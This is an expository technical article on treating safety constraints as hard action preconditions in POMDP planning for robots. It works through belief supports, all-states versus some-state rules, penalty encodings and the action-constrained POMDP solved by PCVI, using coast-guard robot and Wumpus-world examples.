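# Safety constraints as hard action preconditions in planning under partial observability

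## Preconditions, hidden states and beliefs

Planning under partial observability means choosing actions for a machine whose sensors do not reveal the full state of its surroundings. A robot with a good map may still be unable to tell which of several identical doors it is facing, and some of its actions may be impossible or dangerous in some of the places where it could be. One approach is to give every action a precondition, a formula that is true in the states where the action is allowed and false in all others. The planner then maximises its objective over the allowed actions. Checking preconditions takes little more than a lookup when the machine can observe the whole state, but otherwise the planner has to choose without knowing which actions are allowed.

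### What a precondition rules out

Preconditions come from classical planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that assumes a fully visible world in which every action has one predictable result. The lecture slides *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) describe them as tests that predict whether an action can run. In one example, a robot carries containers between loading docks. Its action "take" has three preconditions: the robot is carrying nothing, the robot is at the dock, and the container is at the same dock. If all three hold, the action is applicable and the container ends up on the robot. If any fails, the function that maps a state and an action to a next state is undefined for that pair.

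Some preconditions record physical limits, such as the fact that a robot cannot pick up a container that is somewhere else. Others prohibit actions that the agent could carry out. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. They add a constraint, "dont-disturb", that takes priority over the agent's goals. If a protected condition is true at the start, no action in the plan may make it false. A planner that is about to add the delete command must either drop it or first archive the file to tape. Having a copy on tape then serves as a precondition for deletion, although the command would run without one.

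Both sorts of prohibition can be expressed through the feasible action set A_f(s), which contains the actions whose preconditions are true in state s. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel, Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues (2011), in *Modeling action feasibility in POMDPs with boolean-valued preconditions*, encode this set with an indicator I(a, s), which is 1 if action a belongs to A_f(s) and 0 otherwise. Their test problems include both sorts. In the navigation mazes, the robot may not drive into a wall, and in a rock-sampling task it may not collect a rock where there is none. In an aircraft task, the planner may not switch on its active radar when a target is close to the base, even though it could.

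These cases are treated the same way mathematically, but a mistake has different consequences in each. A robot that tries to collect an absent rock may lose a little time. If it takes an action that is possible but forbidden, the action succeeds and causes damage, so only the planner and whatever checks its commands can keep execution safe.

### The coast-guard robot

Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coast-guard robot that moves along a cliff. They adapted a standard test problem, in which a robot finds its way through a hallway, by replacing the surrounding walls with drops. The robot occupies one square of a grid and can move north, east, south or west. It has to reach a square marked with a star and be certain not to fall on the way. The argument mostly concerns three squares, numbered 1, 2 and 3.

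| Hidden state | Feasible action set A_f(s) | Actions that lead over the cliff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | east | north, south, west |
| 2 | east, west | north, south |
| 3 | east, south, west | north |

Every prohibition in the table is of the "possible but forbidden" sort. If the coast guard robot could see its square, a planner would look up the row and choose the best action in the middle column. Planners for Markov decision processes, which have uncertain outcomes but a visible state, already evaluate preconditions this way. But the robot has only noisy information about its position.

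### The POMDP model

The standard model for such a situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, defines it as a tuple ⟨S, A, Ω, T, O, R⟩:

- S is a finite set of states and A a finite set of actions.
- Ω is a finite set of observations, the possible sensor readings.
- T gives the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s.
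- O gives the probability p(o | s′, a) of observing o once the system is in s′.
- R gives the reward for each step.

A starting distribution b₀ over the states completes the problem. The tuple does not specify where an action is allowed. Blumenthal and Shani (2023), in *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning*, remark that POMDPs that simply enumerate their states typically have no preconditions, so every action can be executed in any state.

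A single observation is a poor basis for a decision, and Spaan gives a two-state example. A robot earns a reward r each time it jumps to the other state and loses r each time it fails to. One action makes it jump from the first state, and the other makes it jump from the second, but its sensors cannot distinguish the states. Suppose r is 1 and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. A deterministic rule with no memory must repeat one action forever, so it scores −8 at best. A rule that alternates the two actions scores at least +8, even if it starts with the wrong one.

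The planner therefore needs a record of the past, and the usual one is the belief: a probability distribution b over the possible current states. If the model is right, the belief contains everything in the history of actions and observations that is useful for choosing well. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = p(o | s′, a) · Σ_s p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / p(o | b, a)

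The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely the new reading is in that state. The denominator is the total probability of that reading, and dividing by it makes the results add up to one.

Suppose a robot stands still and the ground ahead is either clear or ends in a cliff. Its sensor is right 80% of the time, as in one of Spaan's illustrations, and the belief starts at 0.5 for each state. If the first reading is "clear", the weight for clear ground is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the weight for a cliff is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the belief in clear ground rises to 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. After a second "clear", the weights are 0.64 and 0.04, and the belief is 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. This calculation assumes that the sensor's errors are independent. If fog on the lens caused both readings, 0.94 is too high, and the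 update cannot detect the error.

### Belief support

A planner that must rule out a danger has to track every state that is still possible, however unlikely. The belief support is the set of states with nonzero probability under the belief. In the two-state example, it contains both "clear" and "cliff" after any number of readings. Ten "clear" readings push the odds past a million to one, but "cliff" stays in the support because a sensor that errs 20% of the time can err ten times in a row. A state leaves the support only when the model gives zero probability to the observed history ending in that state.

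The support is simpler to update than the belief. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, define the new support as the set of states that the action can reach from some state in the old support and in which the new observation is possible. This update requires only a list of possible transitions and observations, so an engineer without a trustworthy estimate of how often a wheel slips can still track the support, provided the list includes slipping.

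The drawback is that supports can stay very large. Spaan describes a robot in a circular corridor of 26 positions with three identical doors, whose door sensor is right 90% of the time. As the robot moves and takes readings, the belief concentrates in front of the doors, and at one point it identifies the robot's location fairly well. But the support always contains all 26 positions, because every position is possible at the start and both readings can occur everywhere.

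### Policies, value and α-vectors

A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to each belief. Its value is the discounted reward that it can be expected to collect from there:

V^π(b) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. An optimal policy has the highest value at every belief, and its value function V satisfies the Bellman equation:

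V(b) = max over a in A of [ Σ_s R(s, a) b(s) + γ Σ_o p(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

Here b′ is the updated belief after action a and observation o. The maximum is over all of A, so for the coast guard the optimiser compares north, east, south and west at every belief, including beliefs under which three of the four might send the robot over the edge.

There are infinitely many beliefs, so nobody can tabulate V. It does have a convenient shape. Fix a plan of finite length, meaning a first action and a further action for each observation that might follow. For each state, work out the reward that the plan would collect if it started there. The resulting list of numbers, one per state, is an α-vector. The plan's value at a belief is the average of those numbers weighted by the belief, α · b, which is a linear function of b. The best that any plan of that length can do is the largest of these linear functions:

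V_n(b) = max over k of α_k · b

In the two-state example, let stepping forward earn 1 on clear ground and −10 at a cliff, and let waiting earn 0. For a single decision, the α-vectors are (1, −10) and (0, 0). If p is the believed probability of clear ground, stepping forward is worth 11p − 10 and waiting is worth 0, so the lines cross at p = 10/11, or about 0.91. At p = 0.8, the optimal action is to wait. At p = 0.94, it is to step forward, because that gives the highest expected reward despite a chance of about 6% that there is a cliff.

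Computing all the α-vectors exactly is infeasible for most problems. According to a formula Spaan gives, each extra step of lookahead can turn n vectors into |A| · n^|Ω| before any pruning. A maze with 4 actions and 6 observations starts with 4 vectors and has 16,384 candidates after one more step and over 10²⁵ after two. Practical solvers therefore compute vectors only for a limited sample of beliefs and use those vectors for the beliefs in between.

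### Where preconditions and beliefs collide

A precondition is true or false of a state, but the planner chooses actions based on a belief, which usually covers several states with different feasible action sets. Suppose the coast guard robot's belief gives probability one third to each of squares 1, 2 and 3. East is feasible in all three squares and north in none. West is feasible with probability two thirds and south with probability one third, so neither precondition is simply true or false of the belief. The problem remains when the belief is more confident. With probability 0.90 on square 3 and 0.05 on each of the others, going south would still send the robot over the cliff one time in ten.

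The planner needs another rule or more information. A rule could require the precondition to hold in every possible state, or in at least one. *Properly Acting Under Partial Observability with Action Feasibility Constraints* (Chanel and Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2013) instead presents a model in which the robot observes which actions are applicable in its hidden state. The acceptable choice depends on how strict the safety requirement is, and the literature uses three main forms of this requirement.

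- A hard constraint is a requirement that every possible execution must meet, whatever reward is lost.
- An expected-cost constraint is a limit on the average cost over executions, which single executions may exceed; Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as the typical constraint in constrained POMDPs.
- A chance constraint is a limit on the probability that an execution violates a requirement, such as the cap on total collision probability over the planning horizon in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021).

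Preconditions on dangerous actions are meant as hard constraints, but they may not hold once the robot is moving. Proofs, simulations and field trials provide different evidence about whether they do. A proof can cover every execution that the model allows, including those too rare to appear in any test, but not events that the model leaves out. Simulation tests the program as written, including its approximations and bugs, and yields a violation rate for the simulated world. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues ran 500 simulations per policy. Even with no violations in 500 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. A field trial can include events that modellers forget. Nau lists a gripper that slips on a doorknob, a navigation error that takes the robot to the wrong room, and a person who puts an object on the robot, which makes its next action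 inapplicable. However, trials are slow and expensive, and one without violations supports conclusions only about similar conditions.

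## What a precondition can mean when the state is unknown

A planner can require a precondition to hold in every state of the belief support (the all-states rule) or in at least one (the some-state rule). It can also keep all actions available and heavily penalize the infeasible ones, or rely on sensors that report the feasible actions in each observation. The table applies these treatments to the coast guard robot when it is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 3.

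| Treatment | Actions the planner may choose | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| All-states rule | east | none |
| Some-state rule | east, west, south | west 1/3, south 2/3 |
| Penalty on infeasible actions | all four | west 1/3, south 2/3, north certain |
| Feasible set in the observation | all four | depends on whether the reading arrives before the choice |

### Every possible state or at least one

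The all-states rule takes the intersection of the feasible action sets over the belief support, and the some-state rule takes their union:

A_all(b) = ⋂ A_f(s) and A_some(b) = ⋃ A_f(s), over all s with b(s) > 0

The all-states rule is safe if the initial support contains the true state and the model includes every possible transition and observation. The rule allows only actions that are feasible in every state in the support, so any action it allows is feasible in the true state. After the action, the updated support contains the new true state, so the same reasoning applies to the next action.

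Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues reject the rule because it can leave the robot very few permitted actions. On squares 1, 2 and 3 it permits only east. East happens to lead to the star, but the rule would still permit only east if the star were on square a. *Planification de perception et de mission en environnement incertain* (Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel, 2013), a doctoral thesis that returns to the coast guard example, points out that the intersection of the feasible action sets can be empty. The thesis lists five such sets for the squares along the cliff: east alone; east and west; east, west and south; north alone; and west alone. No action belongs to all five, so a robot that starts with no idea of its position is not allowed to move.

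The objection is correct, but the rule is restrictive because the robot lacks information. Suppose no execution may end in a fall and the robot knows only that it is on one of the three squares. No rule can then permit west, because the robot may be on square 1 and would fall. South is ruled out for the same reason. For a hard constraint on fatal actions, the all-states rule is therefore the most permissive rule available at that moment. To permit more, the designer has to give the robot more information or relax the requirement.

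The some-state rule removes only actions that are certain to be infeasible, which on these squares means north. It can fail badly when the possible states require opposite actions. If the robot could be on a square where only east is feasible or on one where only west is, the rule permits both moves, and each is fatal on one of the squares. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues warn that a wrong initial belief can produce such combinations. The rule is more reasonable where a failed precondition does little harm, as in the rock-sampling task, where the all-states rule would keep the rover from sampling until it was certain a rock was there.

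New information reduces the difference between the two rules. If a reading eliminates square 1, the all-states rule permits east and west, while the some-state rule permits east, west and south. If a further reading eliminates square 2, both rules permit east, west and south. In general, the rules agree once all the remaining states have the same feasible action set, even if the robot still cannot tell those states apart.

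### Why a large penalty is not a prohibition

Many modellers avoid choosing between these rules by assigning a large negative reward to each infeasible state-action pair. This works when the state is fully observable, provided that the penalty is large enough and the planner finds the optimal policy. The observed state determines whether an action is infeasible, so the planner weighs the full penalty against the action's possible gain.

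With a hidden state, the planner weighs only the expected penalty. Let p be the believed probability that an action is infeasible, C the penalty, and g the extra reward that the action earns over the best safe alternative when it is feasible. For a single decision, the action wins if (1 − p)g is greater than pC, which means:

p < g / (g + C)

Every finite penalty thus amounts to a tolerated probability of violation. With g = 1, that probability is about 9% for a penalty of 10, 2% for a penalty of 50, and 0.1% for a penalty of 1,000. If the robot's cliff sensor is right 80% of the time and the robot starts with even odds, stepping forward becomes optimal after two "clear" readings in a row at a penalty of 10, three at 50, and five at 1,000. A higher penalty means the robot needs more clear readings before it steps, but no finite penalty rules the step out.

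The designer cannot easily choose the tolerance either, because g depends on the value of what the robot could do afterwards. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues observe that one must solve the problem to know which penalty is high enough, and they still recorded infeasible actions in simulations with a penalty of 50. The right penalty also changes with the task. If all the ordinary rewards double and the penalty stays the same, the robot accepts roughly twice the risk.

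An infinite penalty does prohibit an action, because the action's expected reward is minus infinity if it is infeasible in even one state in the support, however improbable. The penalty is therefore equivalent to the all-states rule and has the same weakness. When no action is feasible in every state in the support, all actions are worth minus infinity, so a 1% risk ranks the same as a 99% risk. In practice, zero times infinity is also undefined in standard floating-point arithmetic, so a belief-weighted sum breaks down when a state with an infinite penalty has zero probability. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues consider rewriting the basic operations to handle infinity and judge this error-prone.

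### Sensing before acting

Contingent planning handles hidden facts with plans that include sensing actions and branch on the results. The field adopts the all-states rule, which Blumenthal and Shani state outright as the condition for an action to be applicable in a belief. The rule follows from how contingent planners define actions and solutions. Brafman and Shani (2014), in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, work with sets of possible states and deterministic actions. They leave the result of an action undefined in any state that fails its preconditions. To update the set, the planner applies the action to each possible state that agrees with the observation. If the action is undefined in one of them, the planner has no successor for that state and cannot determine where the robot might be. A plan also counts as a solution only if it reaches the goal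 from every possible initial state.

Brafman and Shani illustrate the definitions with a simplified version of the Wumpus world, a test problem in which monsters hide on a grid. An agent has to cross a 4 × 4 grid from (1,1) to (4,4). One Wumpus is at (2,3) or (3,2), and another is at (3,4) or (4,3), which makes four possible initial states. The agent cannot see a Wumpus but can smell one from an adjacent square. The precondition for moving into a square is that the square is safe.

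At the start, the all-states rule bars both (2,3) and (3,2), although one of them is safe. The agent can find out which by walking to (1,3), which is next to (2,3) but not to (3,2). Smelling at (2,2) does not help, because that square is next to both and always stinks. If there is a stench at (1,3), the Wumpus is at (2,3) and (3,2) is safe. If the air is clean, (2,3) is safe. Either result rules out two of the four possible states and lets the agent enter one of the barred squares. The agent needs a similar detour for the second pair of squares. As long as the rule applies, the agent can never die, and the problem has no dead ends.

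A planner that considered only currently applicable actions might not find the detour, because the move that makes it worthwhile is not yet allowed. The planner CLG, which Brafman and Shani use for comparison, handles this by planning optimistically. If an action needs a fact that the agent can sense, CLG plans as if the fact were true, as long as the plan senses it first. If sensing shows that the fact is false, CLG makes a new plan instead of carrying out the action. The precondition is therefore still enforced during execution, even though the search assumed it would be met.

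The planner also needs a way to check the rule when there are too many possible states to list. Brafman and Shani's planner, SDR, stores a formula for the initial states and the history of actions and observations. To test a precondition, it uses regression, which rewrites the precondition step by step into a condition on the initial state. In the Wumpus case, SDR checks whether the Wumpus can be at (3,2), given the initial formula, which puts exactly one Wumpus in the first pair of squares, and the stench at (1,3). It cannot, so the move is applicable. SDR needs this check because it plans with a small sample of the possible states, and a precondition that holds throughout the sample may fail in a state outside it.

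All this relies on exact sensing. Blumenthal and Shani model a noisy wall detector as one that turns on a green light when it registers a wall. The robot observes without error whether the light is on, but the light is only statistically related to the wall. This keeps the formalism intact. However, if the light can stay off in front of a wall, then under the all-states rule the robot can never conclude from an unlit light that the way is clear. A detector that gives false alarms but never misses a wall would still work, because an unlit light would then rule out every state with a wall.

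### Feasible actions as part of the observation

A sensor could detect the cliffs around the coast guard robot. It would in effect report the robot's feasible action set, and the modeller could add that report to the ordinary observation. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues argued in 2011 that this would still not guarantee that the robot takes only feasible actions. The robot has no observation before its first action. After that, the planner still maximises over all the actions in the model, so it might choose south even after a reading that excludes it.

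In the standard POMDP, each observation follows an action, so a robot with a uniform initial belief must choose its first action before observing anything. The designer could restrict the initial belief by hand to squares that share a safe action, but if this leaves out the true square, later observations may contradict the belief. As a simpler remedy, the 2013 thesis proposes adding an action that takes a reading without moving the robot. This action must be feasible in every possible initial state. If infeasible actions carry infinite penalties, the planner must then choose it first whenever no other action is safe in all of those states. Taking a reading before the first decision would serve the same purpose.

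The argument about later actions does not hold, because the planner updates its belief on each reading before it chooses again. Suppose the coast guard is on square 1, 2 or 3 and reads "east and west". Bayes' rule gives zero probability to every square with a different feasible action set, which leaves square 2. Along the whole cliff, several squares may share that reading, so the robot may still not know its position, but it knows that south is infeasible on all of them. A theorem in the thesis states that after an exact reading of the feasible set, all states in the belief support have the same feasible actions. The planner still compares all four actions at the updated belief, where the probability p that south is infeasible is 1.

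A finite penalty is then sufficient. In the coast guard example, assume that the robot can collect the star's reward of 1 only once, that safe moves carry no penalty, and that the discount factor is 0.9. An infeasible move with penalty C is worth at most −C + 0.9, and the best feasible move is worth at least 0, so a penalty of 1 excludes every infeasible move. No finite penalty is sufficient while the belief includes squares with different feasible sets.

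Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel therefore reverses the 2011 conclusion and accepts that encoding feasible actions in the observations is enough to guarantee the preconditions. The thesis also proves an equivalence between two models. The first reports the feasible set exactly and optimises only over feasible actions. The second is an ordinary POMDP, built from the first by merging the report into the observation and setting the reward of each infeasible pair to minus infinity. Any policy that is optimal for the POMDP is also optimal for the first model. Both models start with a reading of the feasible set, so the theorem assumes that the designer has already solved the problem of the first action. In the same year, Chanel and Teichteil-Königsbuch described the ordinary versions of their test problems as "equivalent but unstructured POMDPs".

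Part of the 2011 argument still holds. Observing that an action is infeasible does not prevent the planner from choosing it. If the modeller assigns no penalty and models a move over the cliff as leaving the robot in place, that move can tie with the best safe one. The equivalence also applies only to optimal policies, and a practical solver's approximation can overestimate the value of an infeasible action. A planner that removes infeasible actions before it takes the maximum avoids both problems, which is the main argument for treating feasibility as a separate step. However, that planner also depends on exact sensor readings. The thesis assumes that a laser scanner can detect the surrounding walls precisely enough, but notes that wall readings in the original hallway problem contain errors. With such errors, squares with different feasible sets stay in the support, and the trade-off between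 p and C returns.

### When the strict rule is affordable

The all-states rule works well in the Wumpus world because the agent can wait and smell before it moves. The same rule stops the coast guard robot from moving, because the only observations in the thesis's version of that problem concern whether the robot has reached the star. If the robot also had an action that read the cliffs without moving, the rule would permit that action from any starting belief. After an exact reading, the rule would permit every action that is feasible on the robot's true square, so it would delay the robot by one step.

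The choice between the treatments therefore depends on whether the robot can easily take measurements and wait safely. In another case from the thesis, an autonomous helicopter may begin an automatic landing only below 30 metres, but must be at 30 metres or higher to fly to another search zone, because lower down it could hit a tree or a building. If its instruments leave both 25 and 40 metres possible, the all-states rule forbids landing and changing zone, and the some-state rule permits both. A helicopter can hover and take another measurement, so the all-states rule delays it by a few seconds. An aircraft that has to keep moving cannot hover while it measures again, and if none of its manoeuvres is feasible at both altitudes, the all-states rule permits no action.

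Sensing also has to be quick relative to the task. If a robot needs a separate look before each move, a goal five moves away takes ten steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is then worth about 0.35 instead of 0.59. That loss may be acceptable if the looks keep the robot from driving off a cliff, but not if they only rule out a rock that was never there. Where no sensor can rule out the danger, the all-states rule forbids the action permanently, and a designer who needs that action has to accept some probability of violation. A chance constraint at least makes that probability explicit, whereas a penalty leaves it implicit in the rewards.

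### Forbidden actions and forbidden states

A feasible action can still take the robot somewhere it should not be. Pralet, Verfaillie and colleagues separate the two kinds of prohibition in *Constraint-Based Controller Synthesis in Non-Deterministic and Partially Observable Domains* (2010). Their model has no probabilities or rewards. It lists the possible initial states, the possible transitions, and the part of each state that the controller can observe. It then adds two relations:

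- The feasibility relation F(s, c) is true if the controller may apply control c in state s. It covers both physical impossibility and prohibition by the modeller, and it may depend on hidden facts.
- The safety relation R(s) is true if the system may be in state s.

A policy maps the latest observation, and a small memory if needed, to a control. Pralet and colleagues call a policy applicable if the control it prescribes satisfies F in every state the system can reach under that policy. This applies the all-states rule to whole executions. This requirement can be stricter than the rule for beliefs, because a controller with little memory has to use the same control in all reachable states that share the same observation and memory, including some that a full history would rule out.

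Their example is a robot on a grid three squares wide and two high, with squares written as (x, y). A wall separates the two middle squares, (2,1) and (2,2), and the robot starts on one of them. It observes the walls around it but not its position. On both starting squares it sees walls to the north and south, so F permits east and west. The robot has to stop at (2,2), and R forbids (3,1). The preconditions are fully known at the start, yet moving east is dangerous because the robot would enter the forbidden square if it started on (2,1).

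| Policy | Squares visited from (2,2) | Squares visited from (2,1) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| West first, no memory | (1,2), (2,2), (1,2), and so on | (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (1,2), and so on | avoids (3,1) but never stops |
| East first, two memory values | (3,2), (2,2), stop | (3,1), (3,2), (2,2), stop | stops at the goal but may cross (3,1) |
| West first, two memory values | (1,2), (2,2), stop | (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), stop | meets both requirements |

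A policy needs memory to solve the task, because the goal looks exactly like the other starting square. The successful policy changes its memory value when the robot moves east from (1,2). The next time the robot sees walls to the north and south, it must be at the goal, so it stops. A robot that starts on the goal also has to leave and come back, because its first observation doesn't show which of the two squares it is on.

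Pralet and colleagues show that a planner can enforce both relations, F and R, using only the method for handling F. It replaces F with F′ = F ∧ R and the goal G with G′ = G ∧ R, where ∧ means "and". In a forbidden state, every control is infeasible under F′, so an applicable policy cannot continue from there. The state is also not a goal under G′, so the policy cannot successfully stop there. The planner therefore discards any policy that might enter a forbidden state.

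The substitution works because the planner examines complete executions before the robot moves. A program that only evaluated F′ before each command would detect the violation too late. At (2,1) the robot is in a safe state and east is feasible, so F′ holds and the program allows the move. F′ first fails at (3,1), when the robot is already on the forbidden square. To prevent the move, the precondition must treat a control as feasible only if every state it could lead to satisfies R. On this grid, the stricter precondition rules out east from (2,1), and the all-states rule then leaves only west at the start. Looking one step ahead is not always enough, because a permitted state can be a dead end.

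## Optimising over feasible actions only

If a planner learns before each choice which actions are feasible, it can discard the others before comparing values. The action-constrained POMDP (AC-POMDP) includes this step in the model. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues developed the method in 2011, and Chanel and Teichteil-Königsbuch presented it under this name in 2013. The thesis from the same year contains the full derivation.

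On many robots, a separate program called the execution controller checks whether each command is applicable. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel notes that such a controller can block a command and substitute its own simple action, which may interrupt the policy and force the robot to replan. An AC-POMDP planner takes the same information into account in advance, so the policy does not rely on actions that the controller would block.

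### The model

An AC-POMDP adds three things to the ordinary POMDP:

- A table of ones and zeros gives the indicator I(a, s) for every action and state.
- A set Θ lists the possible readings of the feasibility information. Each reading θ is a set of actions, and the robot receives one alongside every ordinary observation o.
- An initial reading arrives before the first action.

The ordinary observation may be noisy, but θ always equals A_f(s) for the hidden state s. Rewards are defined only for feasible state-action pairs, so the modeller doesn't have to choose a reward for infeasible actions.

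To learn from a reading, the planner has to know which states could have produced it. The joint indicator answers this for a whole set of actions:

I(θ, s) = ∏_{a in θ} I(a, s) · ∏_{a not in θ} (1 − I(a, s))

The product is 1 if θ contains exactly the actions that are feasible in s, and 0 otherwise. On square 3 of the coast guard problem, the robot may go east, south or west. For the reading {east, west}, the factors for east, west and north are 1, but the factor for south is 1 − 1 = 0, so the reading rules out square 3, even though both moves it lists would be safe there.

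### One decision cycle

Each cycle has five steps:

1. The robot carries out an action and arrives in a new hidden state.
2. It receives an ordinary observation o and updates its belief with Bayes' rule, as in any POMDP.
3. It receives the reading θ.
4. It projects the belief onto the states whose feasible action set is θ.
5. It chooses the action in θ with the highest value.

At the very beginning, the robot starts at step 3 with its initial belief. The projection in step 4 is another application of Bayes' rule, with the joint indicator as the probability of the reading:

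b̃(s) = I(θ, s) b(s) / Σ_s″ I(θ, s″) b(s″)

The numerator keeps the probability of every state that matches the reading and removes the rest. The denominator is the total probability of the reading, Pr(θ).

To leave some uncertainty, suppose the cliff path also has a square 4 with the same feasible actions as square 2. The robot reads {east, west}.

| Square | Feasible actions | Belief before | I(θ, s) | Belief after |
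|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | east | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | east, west | 0.3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | east, south, west | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | east, west | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The matching squares had a total probability of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so their new probabilities are 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Square 3 was the most likely position before the reading and is now impossible. The robot still cannot tell whether it is in square 2 or square 4.

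### The constrained Bellman equation

After a projection, all states in the belief support have the same feasible action set, which can be written A_f(b). The planner can work this set out from the belief alone, so a policy can still map beliefs to actions, as in an ordinary POMDP. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel derives the following equation for the optimal value:

V(b) = max over a in A_f(b) of [ Σ_s R(s, a) b(s) + γ Σ_o Σ_θ p(o, θ | b, a) V(b′) ]

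Here b′ is the belief after the planner has used both o and θ. The probability of receiving that pair is:

p(o, θ | b, a) = Σ_s′ I(θ, s′) p(o | s′, a) Σ_s p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The planner maximises only over the feasible actions A_f(b), whereas the ordinary equation maximises over all of A. The planner also averages over the feasibility readings that might follow, so an action's value depends partly on which actions it may make feasible later.

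Suppose the robot in the example goes east. Square 3 lies east of square 2, and a new square 5, where again only east and west are feasible, lies east of square 4. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The predicted probabilities are then 0.675 for square 3, 0.075 for square 2, 0.225 for square 5 and 0.025 for square 4. None of these squares has a star, so the probabilities stay the same if the ordinary sensor reports only that there is no star.

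The next feasibility reading will be {east, south, west} with probability 0.675, in which case the robot knows that it is on square 3 and may go south. With probability 0.325 the reading will be {east, west}, and the belief becomes about 0.23 for square 2, 0.08 for square 4 and 0.69 for square 5. The future part of the value of going east is γ(0.675 V(square 3) + 0.325 V(the other belief)). South enters the maximum only in V(square 3), where it is feasible.

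Solvers usually start from a rough value function and apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation again and again. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues prove that this still converges when the maximum covers only feasible actions. Write L for one application of the right-hand side, and U and V for any two value functions. Their theorem states:

‖LV − LU‖ ≤ γ ‖V − U‖

The double bars denote the largest difference between two functions at any belief. An operator with this property is a contraction. To see why L is one, let a* be the action that gives LV its value at a belief where LV is larger than LU. The same action is available when the planner evaluates U, because the feasible set depends on the belief and not on the value function, so LU is at least the value of a* computed with U. Subtracting that value from LV cancels the immediate reward and leaves γ times a weighted average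 of the differences between V and U at later beliefs. This average cannot exceed the largest difference.

At γ = 0.9, 44 applications reduce the initial error to less than 1% of its size. The theorem assumes that the solver updates every belief exactly, which practical solvers cannot do. It also covers only the values, not whether the policy avoids infeasible actions. The restricted maximum excludes those actions from the first iteration onwards.

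### Backing up partial α-vectors

PreCondition Value Iteration (PCVI) solves the constrained equation approximately. It adapts point-based value iteration, a standard POMDP solver that computes α-vectors for a finite sample of beliefs. To build the sample, PCVI first projects the initial belief once for each initial reading possible under it. Then, for each belief in the sample, it simulates the feasible actions and adds the resulting belief farthest from the existing sample.

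In an ordinary solver, an α-vector has one number for every state. In PCVI, each vector belongs to a plan that starts with a particular action and has meaningful numbers only for the states where that action is feasible. On squares 1, 2 and 3, an east vector has three such numbers, a west vector two and a south vector one. North needs no vector because it is not feasible on any of these squares. With at most one vector per action, PCVI therefore needs six numbers instead of twelve. Chanel and Teichteil-Königsbuch describe these as α-vectors "defined over many different belief subspaces".

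A backup extends the existing plans by one step. Let α be a vector from the previous round. For an action a, an observation o and a reading θ, PCVI computes the vector's discounted contribution in each present state s:

α_{a,o,θ}(s) = γ I(a, s) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) p(o | s′, a) I(θ, s′) α(s′)

The factor I(a, s) sets the result to zero in states where a is infeasible, and I(θ, s′) removes next states that would not produce the reading θ. PCVI does this calculation only for vectors whose first action is in θ, since the robot could not start any other plan after that reading.

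For each sampled belief b and each action in A_f(b), PCVI picks the best contribution for every pair (o, θ), sums these contributions and adds the immediate reward. It then keeps the vector for the feasible action with the highest value at b.

The zeros in these vectors are placeholders for missing values, and treating them as real values would cause errors. Suppose every feasible plan from some square has a value of −2 because each move has a negative reward. A plan that starts with an infeasible action has a zero for that square, so it would score higher there than any feasible plan. PCVI prevents this by comparing only vectors whose first action is feasible. At a sampled belief, the selected vectors have real values for every state in the support, and the placeholders are multiplied by a probability of zero.

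The calculation can use α-vectors because the denominator of the projection cancels. The Bellman equation multiplies the value after a reading by Pr(θ), and the projection divides the belief by Pr(θ). At the projected belief in the table above, a vector worth 2 on square 2 and 6 on square 4 has value 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. Multiplying this by the reading's probability of 0.4 gives 1.2. The unprojected probabilities give the same result directly, since 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.2. Each term is a linear function of the original belief, so the solver never has to divide by Pr(θ).

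### The cost of planning for every reading

The robot's future readings are unknown during planning, so the planner has to prepare for all of them. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues report that, in the worst case, this can increase computation by a factor of 2^|A| − 1, the number of non-empty subsets of the |A| actions. This factor is 15 for four actions and 511 for the nine actions in their rock-sampling task. In a French counterpart to that paper, *Modélisation de la faisabilité d'action dans le POMDP avec des préconditions booléennes* (2011), Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel, Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues add that guaranteeing against infeasible actions necessarily requires extra computation.

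The worst case is too pessimistic for most problems. Every reading must be the feasible action set of some state, so there are never more readings than states. The coast guard problem has five of the 15 conceivable sets, and a two-storey maze in the thesis has nine.

The factor also measures the AC-POMDP against a POMDP that receives no feasibility information. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel instead compares it with an ordinary POMDP that receives the same readings as part of its observations. Both planners must then prepare for every θ, and the AC-POMDP takes less computation. For each sampled belief, the ordinary solver evaluates |A| actions and PCVI evaluates |A_f(b)|. In the two-storey maze, the ordinary model has five actions, including one that reads the walls without moving, and an average reading contains 3.5 actions. The expected saving is therefore a factor of 5 / 3.5, or about 1.4. The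 thesis reports a measured factor of at least 2, and PCVI also saves time by extending fewer vectors for each reading.

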